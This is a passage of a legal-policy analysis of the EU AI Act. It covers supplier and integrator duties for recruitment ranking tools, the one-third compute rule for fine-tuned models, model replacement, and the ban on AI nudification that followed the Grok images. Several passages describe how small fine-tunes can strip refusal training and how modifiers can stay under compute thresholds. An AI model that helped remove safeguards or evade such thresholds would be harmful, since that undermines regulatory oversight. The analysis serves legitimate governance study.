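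The integrator has only a limited right to information under these rules. Schnurr argues that under Article 25(4), each request must relate to one of the integrator's specific duties, and that the more an input influences the finished system's risks, the more the integrator may ask. A ranking tool gets most of its behaviour from one model, so by this measure its integrator could request a lot of information about that model.

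Security is a fair reason to withhold some details of the model's vulnerabilities. Schnurr suggests publishing general facts, sharing more sensitive ones under confidentiality agreements, and sending the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted third party that can check them. This would largely remove the potential conflict between the maker's duty to protect its model and the integrator's need to understand it. But Article 25(4) describes a duty towards the integrator, and Schnurr accepts that telling a regulator instead currently has no separate legal basis. Relying on an outside check would also suit security flaws better than bias, because the integrator needs a description of a bias to correct it, but can manage without knowing exactly how an attack works if someone it trusts has confirmed that the defence holds.

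### What happens when the supplier excludes high-risk use

The duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. An integrator that makes that change anyway can still become a provider. It then has all the high-risk duties but no right to cooperation under Article 25(2), and the supplier is probably entitled to end its access.

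What counts as "clearly specified" is uncertain. Schnurr notes that the act does not settle where the statement must appear, or whether the supplier must also take technical steps, such as making the system refuse to rank applicants.

Suppliers have a second reason to write such a clause. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, a general system is itself high-risk if its maker neither limits its uses nor excludes high-risk ones. An integrator that put its own name on such a system would become the provider under a different rule, Article 25(1)(a), and the supplier would owe it cooperation. To avoid the high-risk category, the supplier has to exclude high-risk uses consistently in all its materials. That exclusion will usually also satisfy the exception in Article 25(2), so the supplier has to neither do a conformity assessment nor help someone else do one. A supplier might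 still leave the clause out to sell to recruitment firms, but one that earns little from them has no obvious reason to.

The documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b) still applies despite the clause, since it has no exception for makers that forbid high-risk use. The integrator can learn what kind of data went into the model and what its general limits are, but it does not get access for testing or an account of failures relevant to hiring. The documentation also includes the acceptable-use policy, so the integrator may learn from it that recruitment is forbidden.

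Article 25(4) also has no exception for uses that a supplier's terms of service exclude. Read literally, it requires a written agreement with every supplier whose product is inside the high-risk system. This would close the gap only if the integrator could make the supplier sign, and nothing in Article 25 obliges a supplier to accept recruitment firms as customers. An integrator that sells the tool without an agreement is itself in breach.

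The clause therefore works more or less as a ban for integrators that obey the law, and they have to find another model. This is tolerable for applicants, who are better off without a ranking tool that nobody can properly assess. The gap concerns integrators that ignore the clause. They have legal duties but lack the information to fulfil them, and the supplier may not know that these integrators exist.

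Schnurr proposes a narrower reading of Article 25(4). A supplier would have duties only if it had a direct contract with the integrator concerning the high-risk system, and it could avoid them by clearly excluding high-risk use. The exclusion would not protect a supplier with such a contract if its marketing or the circumstances showed that it knew about the high-risk use and had accepted it. The aim is to stop high-risk requirements from spreading to ordinary digital services. For example, an AI agent may consult a search engine while assessing an applicant, and the search company could hardly sign a written agreement with everyone whose agent might do this.

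That is a good reason to exempt the search engine, but a much weaker one to exempt the maker of the model that produces the ranking, especially as Schnurr also argues that suppliers should share more when their input has more influence on the risks. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that provided support or input for both of Schnurr's papers, and the narrower reading would protect suppliers of general systems like those Microsoft sells. Schnurr states that the views are personal.

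Long supply chains are a separate problem. Suppose the integrator builds on an assistant from one company, and the assistant uses three models and two data services from five others. Read literally, Article 25(4) requires the integrator to have six agreements, some with companies whose names it may not know. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which the integrator has one agreement with the assistant's supplier, and that supplier gets the information from its own suppliers. This is more practical, but Article 25(4) imposes no clear duty between the assistant's supplier and the companies behind it, so whether the information reaches the integrator depends on their private contracts.

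Cloud marketplaces raise the same difficulty. Meyers and colleagues find that the act hardly accounts for such intermediaries, and they report that Microsoft's catalogue offered more than 1,700 models in late 2025. If only a direct contract creates a duty, the duty falls on the cloud company, which did not train most of these models and may know little about them.

### When the model's weights are public

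An integrator can also build its tool on an open-weight model, which it downloads and runs on its own computers. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components, but not those of general-purpose models. The publisher of an open model therefore seems to need a written agreement with every integrator that builds a high-risk system on it. Meyers and colleagues cite Meta's statement that tens of thousands of start-ups were using or evaluating Llama 2. Even if only 1% of 20,000 such firms worked on high-risk products, Meta would have had to negotiate 200 agreements with firms that had never had to contact it. Standard terms attached to the licence might be enough, but the act does not say so.

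The other duties are weaker for open models. Article 53(2) exempts makers of open-source models from the documentation duty if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the model does not pose systemic risk. Article 25(2) probably does not apply, because someone who publishes only weights has supplied a model rather than a system.

| What the integrator builds on | Documentation, Article 53(1)(b) | Cooperation, Article 25(2) | Written agreement, Article 25(4) |
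|---|---|---|---|
| A general system, with no exclusion of high-risk use | Yes, from the model's maker | Yes | Yes |
| A general system whose supplier clearly excludes high-risk use | Yes, from the model's maker | No | Yes on the wording, no on Schnurr's reading |
| A bare model that the maker runs on its own servers | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| An open-source model without systemic risk | No | Probably not | Yes on the wording, but hard to arrange |
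| An open-source model with systemic risk | Yes | Probably not | Yes on the wording, but hard to arrange |

The integrator is probably worse off in the second row, where it has neither the weights nor the supplier's help, than in the fourth, which looks the worst. In the fourth row it has its own copy of the model, so it doesn't need anyone to give it technical access. It can run as many tests as it likes, keep complete logs and decide when to change versions. It still lacks knowledge of the training data and of failures that the maker or other users have found.

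### An office assistant that compares CVs

Unlike the integrator, an employer may become a provider without setting out to build a recruitment tool. Suppose it buys a general office assistant for all its staff. Its recruiters still read applications and decide whom to interview, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr uses a similar example and finds it unclear whether the employer has changed the assistant's purpose and so become a provider.

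According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, so the tool could be high-risk even if recruiters apply their own judgement. The exception for preparatory tasks may cover a plain summary, but Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers expect. The exceptions never cover profiling, and a table that compares candidates' suitability looks a lot like profiling.

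The employer's best argument is that a system's intended purpose comes from its provider's documents and marketing, and a recruiter who types a question into a chat window has produced neither. DLA Piper (2026) would answer that the user sets the purpose of a general system. But if every use sets a purpose, one recruiter can make their employer the provider of a high-risk system by using a chatbot for a few minutes.

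There is a serious case for a low threshold. Suppose the assistant puts 200 job applications in a table and the recruiter reads only the 20 that look best. For the other 180 applicants, the result is the same as if the employer had bought a dedicated ranking tool. But someone would have tested a dedicated tool's rankings, and the employer would have to tell applicants about the system, keep logs and assign someone to oversee it. None of these high-risk duties applies to the assistant unless this use makes it a high-risk system. A high threshold would give employers a reason to choose the product that nobody has tested for hiring. If the assistant's supplier has excluded high-risk use, there may be no company besides the employer to hold responsible.

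Schnurr gives the main argument for a high threshold. General systems are meant for many purposes, so a low threshold could turn a great many ordinary users into providers, contrary to the act's aim of matching duties to risk. Schnurr also gives an example from outside hiring, in which university teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the answers by hand. A firm with 20 employees could need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment because its office manager summarised some CVs. It would know even less about the model than a professional integrator does. Most such firms would probably break the law without noticing, which would not protect applicants either.

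Provider status is a clumsy remedy here because it is all or nothing. It should probably depend on whether the employer has adopted systematic comparison as a practice, or knows about it and lets it continue. A saved prompt that recruiters run for every vacancy would then make the employer a provider, even if no manager had formally approved it, but a single summary would not. This resembles the test of knowledge and acceptance that Schnurr proposes for suppliers, and it gives employers an affordable way to avoid provider status by forbidding such comparisons and checking that recruiters comply. Its obvious weakness is that an employer that never asks can say it never knew. Authorities could therefore treat an employer that gives recruiters the assistant without any rules on its use as having accepted what they do with it.

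Such a test is harder to apply to AI agents. If asked to help fill a vacancy, an assistant with access to the company's email and files might start sorting applicants even though nobody told it to. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to this case because the purpose comes from the system's behaviour rather than from anyone's decision. The European Commission said in May 2026 that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that would explain in more detail when someone else becomes a provider.

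### CERRE's proposal for value-chain neutrality

In 2025, Meyers and colleagues, also writing for CERRE, proposed a broader principle of "value-chain neutrality", under which the law should not favour one way of organising the supply of AI over another without a clear reason, such as accountability. Before a product goes on sale, one company, such as the system's provider, can still have the main responsibility, which avoids duplicated work. After sale, everyone in the chain should have to share the information others need to meet their duties and deal with incidents. The AI Office would support this with guidance and templates, and possibly a way to settle disputes.

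The integrator would still do the conformity assessment for the recruitment tool. If employers later noticed that the tool gave lower scores to people with career breaks, the model's maker, any cloud company in between and the employers would all have to help find the cause. At present, the help an integrator can demand depends on whether it bought a system or a bare model, and on the supplier's terms. Those differences have little to do with the risk to applicants, which is a good argument for the principle.

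The proposal's backers are relevant to how much weight it deserves. Amazon, Microsoft, the IT company TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT supported or contributed to the 2025 project. Amazon and Microsoft supply models and cloud services to integrators, so they would benefit from a rule that leaves the main responsibility before sale with the system's provider. The duty to share information after sale would not obviously benefit them, however, so the paper does not simply defend their interests.

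A more substantial objection is that the proposal's strictest requirements apply after the tool is sold, by which time it may already have rejected people. The integrator needs information about the model's weaknesses before the sale, when it must complete the conformity assessment.

Another difficulty is that much of CERRE's approach relies on contracts, and a small integrator cannot negotiate with a large AI company on equal terms. Schnurr acknowledges this and adds that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it matters most. The new fines should help, but only where a duty exists.

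Other groups have asked for more from the companies that make the models. While the act was still under negotiation, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2023) wanted a duty of mutual assistance that was not limited to high-risk areas. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* argues that providers of the most advanced general-purpose systems should make them meet European requirements as far as possible before sale, so that small firms have less to do. Neither group was replying to CERRE. The alliance's members would save money under its proposal, much as some of CERRE's would under Schnurr's. The alliance's approach would help most with faults that every product inherits from the model, and less with hiring, because the model's maker cannot test rankings for jobs and applicants it knows nothing about.

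Neutrality is also hard to reconcile with Schnurr's narrower reading of Article 25(4). The 2025 paper proposes that every company in the chain share information after sale, while the 2026 proposal would let a supplier avoid the main legal duty to do so by excluding high-risk use. A compromise would let suppliers refuse recruitment customers but require them to help investigate once they learn that a recruitment tool uses their model. An applicant's chance of finding out what went wrong would then no longer depend on whether the supplier's contract excludes high-risk use.

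## European Union: the model is fine-tuned or replaced after release

In arrangement 3, an AI company publishes its model's weights, and an integrator downloads a copy, trains it further and builds a recruitment tool on it. Suppose the original took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, which makes it a systemic-risk model. The integrator fine-tunes its copy on 100,000 old job applications and recruiters' decisions about them. The integrator now has a model that exists nowhere else, and it may have become a model provider as well as a system provider.

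### The one-third rule

According to a recital of the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the act does not specify how much change this takes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

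For an original of 6 × 10^25 operations, the line is 2 × 10^25. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model has 500 billion parameters, each application has 2,000 tokens and the integrator goes through the whole set three times, the fine-tune takes:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (100,000 × 2,000 × 3) = 1.8 × 10^21 operations

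This is about 1/11,000 of the threshold. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the computing would cost about $1,300, while reaching the threshold would cost about $14 million. The integrator would need more than 3.3 billion applications to cross it in a single pass.

The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A third of the original compute corresponds roughly to a third of the original training data, whatever the model's size. The Commission reasons that a company using that much new data should document it, and that the original maker could not reasonably have foreseen how such a change would affect systemic risk.

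Integrators often do not know the original model's training compute because its maker has not published it. If they also cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

| Original model | Actual training compute | Line if the integrator knows this | Line if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

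The fallback is six times lower in the first row and 90 times lower in the second. If a maker keeps its figures secret, its customers can therefore face a stricter rule for the same work. The recruitment fine-tune is below all four thresholds.

A company above the threshold only has to document its changes and the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) interprets the guidelines as applying the model rules from 2 August 2025 to anyone who significantly changes an older model, even though the original's maker has until August 2027.

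When a modification falls below the threshold, it is unclear who must keep the model's documentation accurate. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers that the original maker remains responsible unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. This reading is hard to apply to published weights, since the maker may not know that the integrator exists and the act does not require the integrator to report its changes. Orrick suggests that makers use contracts to demand reports and audit rights, but warns that an open model could lose its open-source exemptions under such terms, because the exemptions depend on everyone being free to modify it. The gap is small for recruitment tools, where the integrator must describe the fine-tuning in the tool's own technical documentation, but possibly nobody has to describe it for a product outside the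 high-risk list.

The rules on systems do not depend on how much compute the integrator used to fine-tune the model. The integrator sells a tool for ranking applicants, so from 2 December 2027 it is the provider of a high-risk system, whether it used 10^21 operations or none.

Suppose an employer buys a tool that the vendor has already assessed and retrains it on 100,000 of its own job applications. If the vendor did not plan for this retraining in its assessment, and the retraining affects the tool's compliance, for example by making it less accurate for older applicants, the employer becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b). Retraining that costs about $1,300 in computing can therefore move the main high-risk duties from the vendor to the employer, without giving either of them any duties for the model.

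### Small changes with large effects

Suppose someone fine-tunes the same model on 1,000 examples of it helping with cyberattacks, each 500 tokens long. This takes 1.5 × 10^18 operations, about one 13-millionth of the threshold, but so few examples can undo much of a model's training to refuse such requests. The recruitment fine-tune is far less dangerous, though it uses 1,200 times as much compute.

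*Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, that let a developer produce a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a training compute threshold. The developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model, or let a model compute for much longer when it answers. None of the threshold laws the paper compares attaches a duty to the last technique. The list shows that these techniques are possible, but not how often modifiers use them.

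A modifier can also avoid the rule by distilling a stronger model into its copy, because it does not have to count the compute used to train the stronger model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it may have to count the compute used to generate the training examples, but this is usually a tiny share of the total.

The rule also works poorly for repeated changes. If an integrator fine-tunes the original four times, using 6 × 10^24 operations for each, no single change exceeds the threshold, but the total of 2.4 × 10^25 does. Orrick finds no answer in the guidelines on whether to add the changes together, and advises companies to keep a running total.

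A similar gap exists just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a modifier adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold, but the modifier has used less than a third of the original model's compute. Based on compute alone, neither company has to notify the Commission, although the Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

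One alternative is to classify changes by kind. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg treat new instructions, access to extra documents and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking as substantial. The cyberattack fine-tune would then count as substantial at any level of compute. This approach is less helpful for the recruitment tool. Recruiters' past decisions are arguably human feedback, so a small software firm could become a model provider by training a model on its customers' choices of CVs.

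That unpredictability is the main argument for the Commission's threshold, which a company can check before it starts fine-tuning, without testing for dangerous abilities outside its expertise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that most fine-tuning stays outside the rules, so that companies can build on existing models without an excessive burden. Requiring more documentation would also do little to prevent the worst cases, since someone who removes safeguards to attack a power station would not comply.

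The line also leaves some responsibility with the original maker, which can act on it. If the maker cannot foresee modifications above the line, it should still be able to foresee many of those below. A company that publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model knows that people will try to remove its safeguards, and it can test before release how easily they would succeed. After release, it can do very little. This argument fails for models without systemic risk, because their makers have no duty to run such tests.

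The simplicity of a compute threshold is less of an advantage if nobody can check the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing threshold regimes have no independent technical way to verify reported training compute, or to establish whether someone has used fine-tuning or distillation to get around a threshold. The Commission's guidelines also accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. A regulator with access to a modified model could more easily test whether it still refuses dangerous requests than work out how much compute went into it.

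The Commission should probably keep the one-third compute threshold for ordinary fine-tuning and add a second criterion for companies that deliberately remove safeguards from a systemic-risk model or train it in a dangerous skill. The guidelines already allow this, because the test is whether the change is significant, and compute is only an indication of that. But according to the FAQ, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the circumstance it gives is crossing the threshold. A company relying on the FAQ could reasonably conclude that no modification below the threshold would make it a provider.

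### When the supplier replaces the model

In arrangement 2, the AI company keeps control of the model. Suppose the AI company replaces the model with a newer version after the integrator has completed its conformity assessment. The tool's code, prompt and purpose stay the same, but it ranks some applicants differently.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify its intended purpose. In Schnurr's example, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model underlying a screening tool, and the replacement significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Schnurr concludes that whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the vendor anticipated such an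 update.

The purpose stays the same here, so the integrator has to work out whether the change affects compliance. Suppose the tool's shortlisting decisions matched an expert panel's 84% of the time with the old model and 88% with the new one, but for applicants over 50 the match rate fell from 83% to 74%. The tool is better on average, but the integrator can no longer rely on its old evidence about accuracy and bias.

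The meaning of "affected" is less clear when the differences are small. Schnurr proposes that the AI Office publish criteria, such as whether a change adds functions that create risks or significantly alters accuracy or bias, with examples of changes that do and do not count. EU guidance on software in medical devices already includes such examples. As of June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing its guidance.

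*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) offers a more philosophical test. A system remains the same if it keeps its function, its requirements for working properly and its overall level of performance against them, except for changes that its documentation set out in advance. The test usefully makes providers state what they are holding constant. But an overall level combines many measurements into one, so better average accuracy could offset the worse results for applicants over 50. Taken literally, the test would also treat a system with an unplanned improvement as a new system, which would discourage suppliers from making such improvements.

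If the replacement is a substantial modification, the tool legally becomes a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. The integrator could probably keep its evidence on logging and on the recruiter's screen, but would have to retest accuracy, bias and robustness and rewrite its description of the model.

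A planned change does not count as a substantial modification. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented, but it concerns systems that continue to learn after sale, and a system does not obviously learn when its supplier swaps one model for another. The integrator has a better argument under Article 3(23), which excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment.

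Under Article 25(1)(b), a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. An AI company that updates its model could therefore, in theory, become the provider of a recruitment tool built on that model, even if it does not know the tool exists. It would be more sensible to treat the integrator as making the change, since it chose to build on a model that someone else can update.

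The European Commission explains on its AI Act help site that, under the rules on models, it treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells them under new names. It chose this approach because it had not yet found a good way to separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

| Change | Under the rules on models | Under the rules on systems |
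|---|---|---|
| The AI company heavily retrains its own model after release | Still the same model | The recruitment tool may need a new assessment |
| The AI company switches to a model from a new pre-training run | A new model with its own documentation | No new assessment if the integrator planned for it |
| The integrator fine-tunes a copy with 1.8 × 10^21 operations and sells a recruitment tool | The integrator is probably not a model provider | The integrator is the provider of a high-risk system |
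| An employer retrains an assessed tool in a way its vendor did not plan | The employer is probably not a model provider | The employer may become the provider |

Both approaches can be reasonable, since one depends on the model's origin and the other on its effect on applicants. But an integrator cannot rely on an AI company's statement that, legally, the model has not changed.

Replacing the model could also end the exemption for tools already on sale on 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a significant design change makes such tools subject to all the high-risk requirements. If a new model counts as such a change, an AI company that retires its old version in 2028 could force all integrators still relying on the exemption to do their first assessments at the same time.

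### Urgent fixes and stable rankings

The AI company may have good reasons to change the model overnight. Its Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risks lasts throughout the model's life, and the Commission can request that it add safeguards or recall the model. Article 15, however, requires the integrator to keep the tool's performance consistent, and the integrator's evidence comes from the version it tested.

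If the AI company discovers that its model gives useful help with attacks on power stations, it could tighten the filter that screens requests, retrain the model or withdraw that version. Any of these could affect the recruitment tool. Retraining might change thousands of rankings. A stricter filter might block the CV of a security specialist who lists experience in analysing malicious software, and the tool might then leave that applicant off the list.

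The two duties fall on different companies, so they conflict less than they first appear to. The AI company can make its fix immediately, and the integrator can suspend the tool until it has tested the new version. Employers would lose the tool for a few weeks, but recruiters can read applications themselves. Suspending a tool is harder in other settings. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system's risk score sets the alarm thresholds in another, so even a planned update to the first can make the second less reliable.

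A more serious problem arises if the AI company does not tell the integrator that the model has changed. The integrator would keep supplying a tool whose evidence describes an older model, and could be in breach without having changed anything. Schnurr finds little in the act on how companies should inform each other of modifications.

The regulators may also coordinate poorly. The AI Office must notify national authorities before it withdraws a system, but this duty does not cover models. The authority that supervises a recruitment tool might therefore first hear about the recall of its underlying model from employers whose tool had stopped working.

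In arrangement 3, nobody can replace the integrator's copy of the model, so its rankings stay stable, but the integrator gets no fixes unless it looks for them. A recall could stop new downloads without removing existing copies. This is probably tolerable for a tool that only ranks applications, but much less so for a general assistant built on the same weights.

### Change plans, fixed versions and notice

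The integrator's best protection is probably a detailed plan in its original conformity assessment. Annex IV of the act requires technical documentation to describe planned changes to the system and its performance. For the recruitment tool, the plan could specify 5,000 test applications, the minimum accuracy overall and for each applicant group, and what the integrator will do if a new model fails. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) compares the EU rules with guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which recommends that a company record a failed modification and not implement it.

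The same paper covers systems that providers retrain regularly. A provider must declare the system's level of accuracy, but results from one trained version do not describe the next. The paper therefore interprets that level as a property of the training procedure. To measure it, a provider would repeat the training several times and report how much the results vary. For procedures like those in the paper, a full audit takes minutes to hours of compute. An integrator that fine-tunes its own copy of a model could easily run this audit, but one that rents a model cannot repeat the AI company's training and can test only the versions it receives.

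A plan can also be too broad. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how much to include, since a wider assessment now means fewer new ones later. A plan that allowed any future model would exempt every replacement from a new assessment without giving anyone a reason to trust the replacement. A plan for monthly retraining on the same kind of applications is much more credible than one for a new generation of models not yet built.

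Small changes can also add up. If the plan allows each update to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could take the tool from 84% to 74% while staying within the plan. The integrator should therefore compare each update with the version it originally assessed. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but accepts that this would add to the compliance burden.

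A plan is of limited use if the integrator has to accept the new model before testing it. Some AI companies already let customers choose a dated version, and they announce its retirement date in advance. If testing and reassessment take six weeks, an integrator with 90 days' notice can keep using the old version until the work is done.

Keeping a fixed version available is harder to justify when the old model is dangerous. The AI company might keep it available only to customers with narrow, controlled uses, because a recruitment tool that sends CVs and receives scores gives an attacker much less opportunity than an open chatbot. Restricting access in this way would not be enough if the Commission had required a recall.

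The written agreement under Article 25(4) should treat routine updates and urgent fixes differently. The AI company could promise the integrator 90 days' notice of routine updates. Urgent fixes would take effect at once, but the company would explain them the same day, as far as security allowed, and give the integrator access for testing. If the company promised 90 days' notice of every change, an urgent fix could force it to choose between breaching its contract and breaching Article 55. To help small integrators, the AI Office should include such terms in its voluntary model agreement.

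The integrator should also check for model changes itself. Under the European Union's omnibus, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the recruitment rules begin. The template could include a simple test, such as running the same 200 applications through the tool every morning. An integrator that did this would notice many unannounced model replacements within a day and could suspend the tool before recruiters relied on the new rankings.

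## European Union: an image generator that can undress people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social media platform X could use xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised versions of photos of real people, including children, with a few words of instruction. The AI Act already had rules on large models and on sensitive uses, but neither set clearly required xAI to prevent Grok from making these images. The EU has since added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and depends partly on what a system can do.

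### The images and the investigations

X has built Grok into its platform in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, places the images in late 2025 and early 2026, while Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* dates the start of the scandal to January. xAI said on 14 January that it had restricted image editing, according to The News' *EU investigates Musk's X over whether Grok breached rules*. The company had also blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", but did not name the countries.

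All the figures for the number of images are estimates. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, for at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. LexisNexis (2026) reports the centre's estimate of three million images of women and children within days. Vergnolle cites the centre's research for at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. "Sexualised" is broader than "nude", so the new ban would probably cover only some of these images.

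The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The issues include whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, such as illegal content and gender-based violence, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report on those functions before introducing them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

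The UK regulator Ofcom also opened an investigation of X in January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, which matches the Online Safety Act. French prosecutors were also looking into the affair by March, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle links to.

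Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, ten months into the EU case, that its outcome was still open. Ten months is not unusually long for such a case. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and announced its preliminary findings on scam advertisements more than two and a half years later (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

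### Why the existing rules did not settle it

The list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, but not editing pictures for the public. Listing it would not have helped in January 2026, because the high-risk rules had not started to apply.

The transparency rules had not taken effect either. Since August 2026 they have required labels on deepfakes, and generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. A label shows viewers that a nude image is fake but does little for the person pictured, whose classmates or colleagues have still seen it.

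The rules on systemic-risk models come closer to covering an image generator that can undress people. They had applied since August 2025 to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but a chatbot can pass image requests to a separate, much smaller model. If Grok's image model was below the threshold, xAI's main duties were to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data, none of which requires checking whether the model will undress people.

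If the model was above the threshold, xAI had to assess systemic risks. About 200,000 images a day surely meet the scale requirement in the definition of systemic risk, and harm to fundamental rights counts. The definition also requires the risk to be specific to the most capable models, which is harder to show. Websites were offering the same service with freely available models, and the images spread because Grok was built into a huge social network, which has little to do with training compute.

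The code of practice does not settle the question either. xAI signed its safety and security chapter, which lists four risks that signatories must always consider. The closest is harmful manipulation, but that means influencing what people believe or do, not altering photos of them. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A careful company could well have included undressing among these, but it could also have argued that undressing did not meet the definition of a systemic risk.

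Nobody could enforce the model rules in January either, because the AI Office started enforcing the act only on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). So there was a reasonable argument that xAI had a duty under Article 55, but it was not clear that it did, and there was no prospect of an immediate fine.

### How lawmakers added the ban

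The Commission's original omnibus proposal did not change the act's prohibitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, political groups in the Parliament and several governments then proposed adding intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material to them.

Spain proposed the ban in the Council. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that Ireland and Belgium backed the idea, though Belgium did not want it to delay the omnibus. Finland opposed new prohibitions because they could delay the whole law. Slovenia supported Spain's aim but warned against duplicating existing EU law, a fair concern because the Commission was already investigating X under the Digital Services Act.

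Negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in a Parliament statement. That describes the rule well for apps made to undress people, but for general image generators it works more like a duty to have effective safeguards.

### What Article 5 now prohibits

Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, made without their explicit consent. The consent has to cover the particular image, so agreeing to one nude picture does not count as consent to another. Article 5(1)(bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. It has no exception for consent, but national law can allow some activities, such as police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards.

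Paragraph 1a limits both prohibitions. A provider may not put a system on the market if producing such material is its intended purpose. Even if it is not, the provider is in breach when all of the following are true:

- the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make such material a reasonably foreseeable result
- users can reproduce that result without "significant technical modification"
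- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported

The ban applies a capability test to systems. The high-risk rules start from a system's intended purpose, while the model rules mostly start from training compute. Under the ban, the provider of a small system can be in breach because of one specific ability, however the system is marketed and however little compute was used to train the model. Recital 12 adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing the ability to generate images. They need safeguards when they supply it to others.

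The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood and match the state of the art. If users make a million attempts a day, a filter that stops 99.9% of them still lets through 1,000 images. The provider could argue that no filter is perfect, but if 900 of those images came from prompts that used the same wording to get past the filter, the provider would have to block that wording once it knew about it.

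Recital 12 suggests measures such as removing certain images from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and letting victims report images. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so what counts as adequate may become clearer.

The ban does not cover everything the public complained about with Grok. According to recital 12, it excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. A fake picture of a real woman in a bikini can therefore remain lawful under Article 5, even if she finds it degrading. The ban on intimate images also does not cover cartoonish images or nudes of people who do not exist.

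### Three products under the test

| Product | What decides the case | Likely result | Who supervises the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app made to undress people | Whether it reliably obtains the depicted person's consent | Usually unlawful | National authority |
| A general image generator with filters | Whether the filters work and the provider fixes failures | Lawful if both are true | AI Office, if one corporate group made the model and the system |
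| An undressing app built on an open-weight model | The app's purpose, whatever model it uses | App usually unlawful; the model's maker probably outside the ban if it published only weights | National authority |

The undressing app is the easiest case because its advertising makes its purpose clear. It could remain lawful if it generated images only of people who had agreed to appear in them. Under Recital 12, such an app should reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

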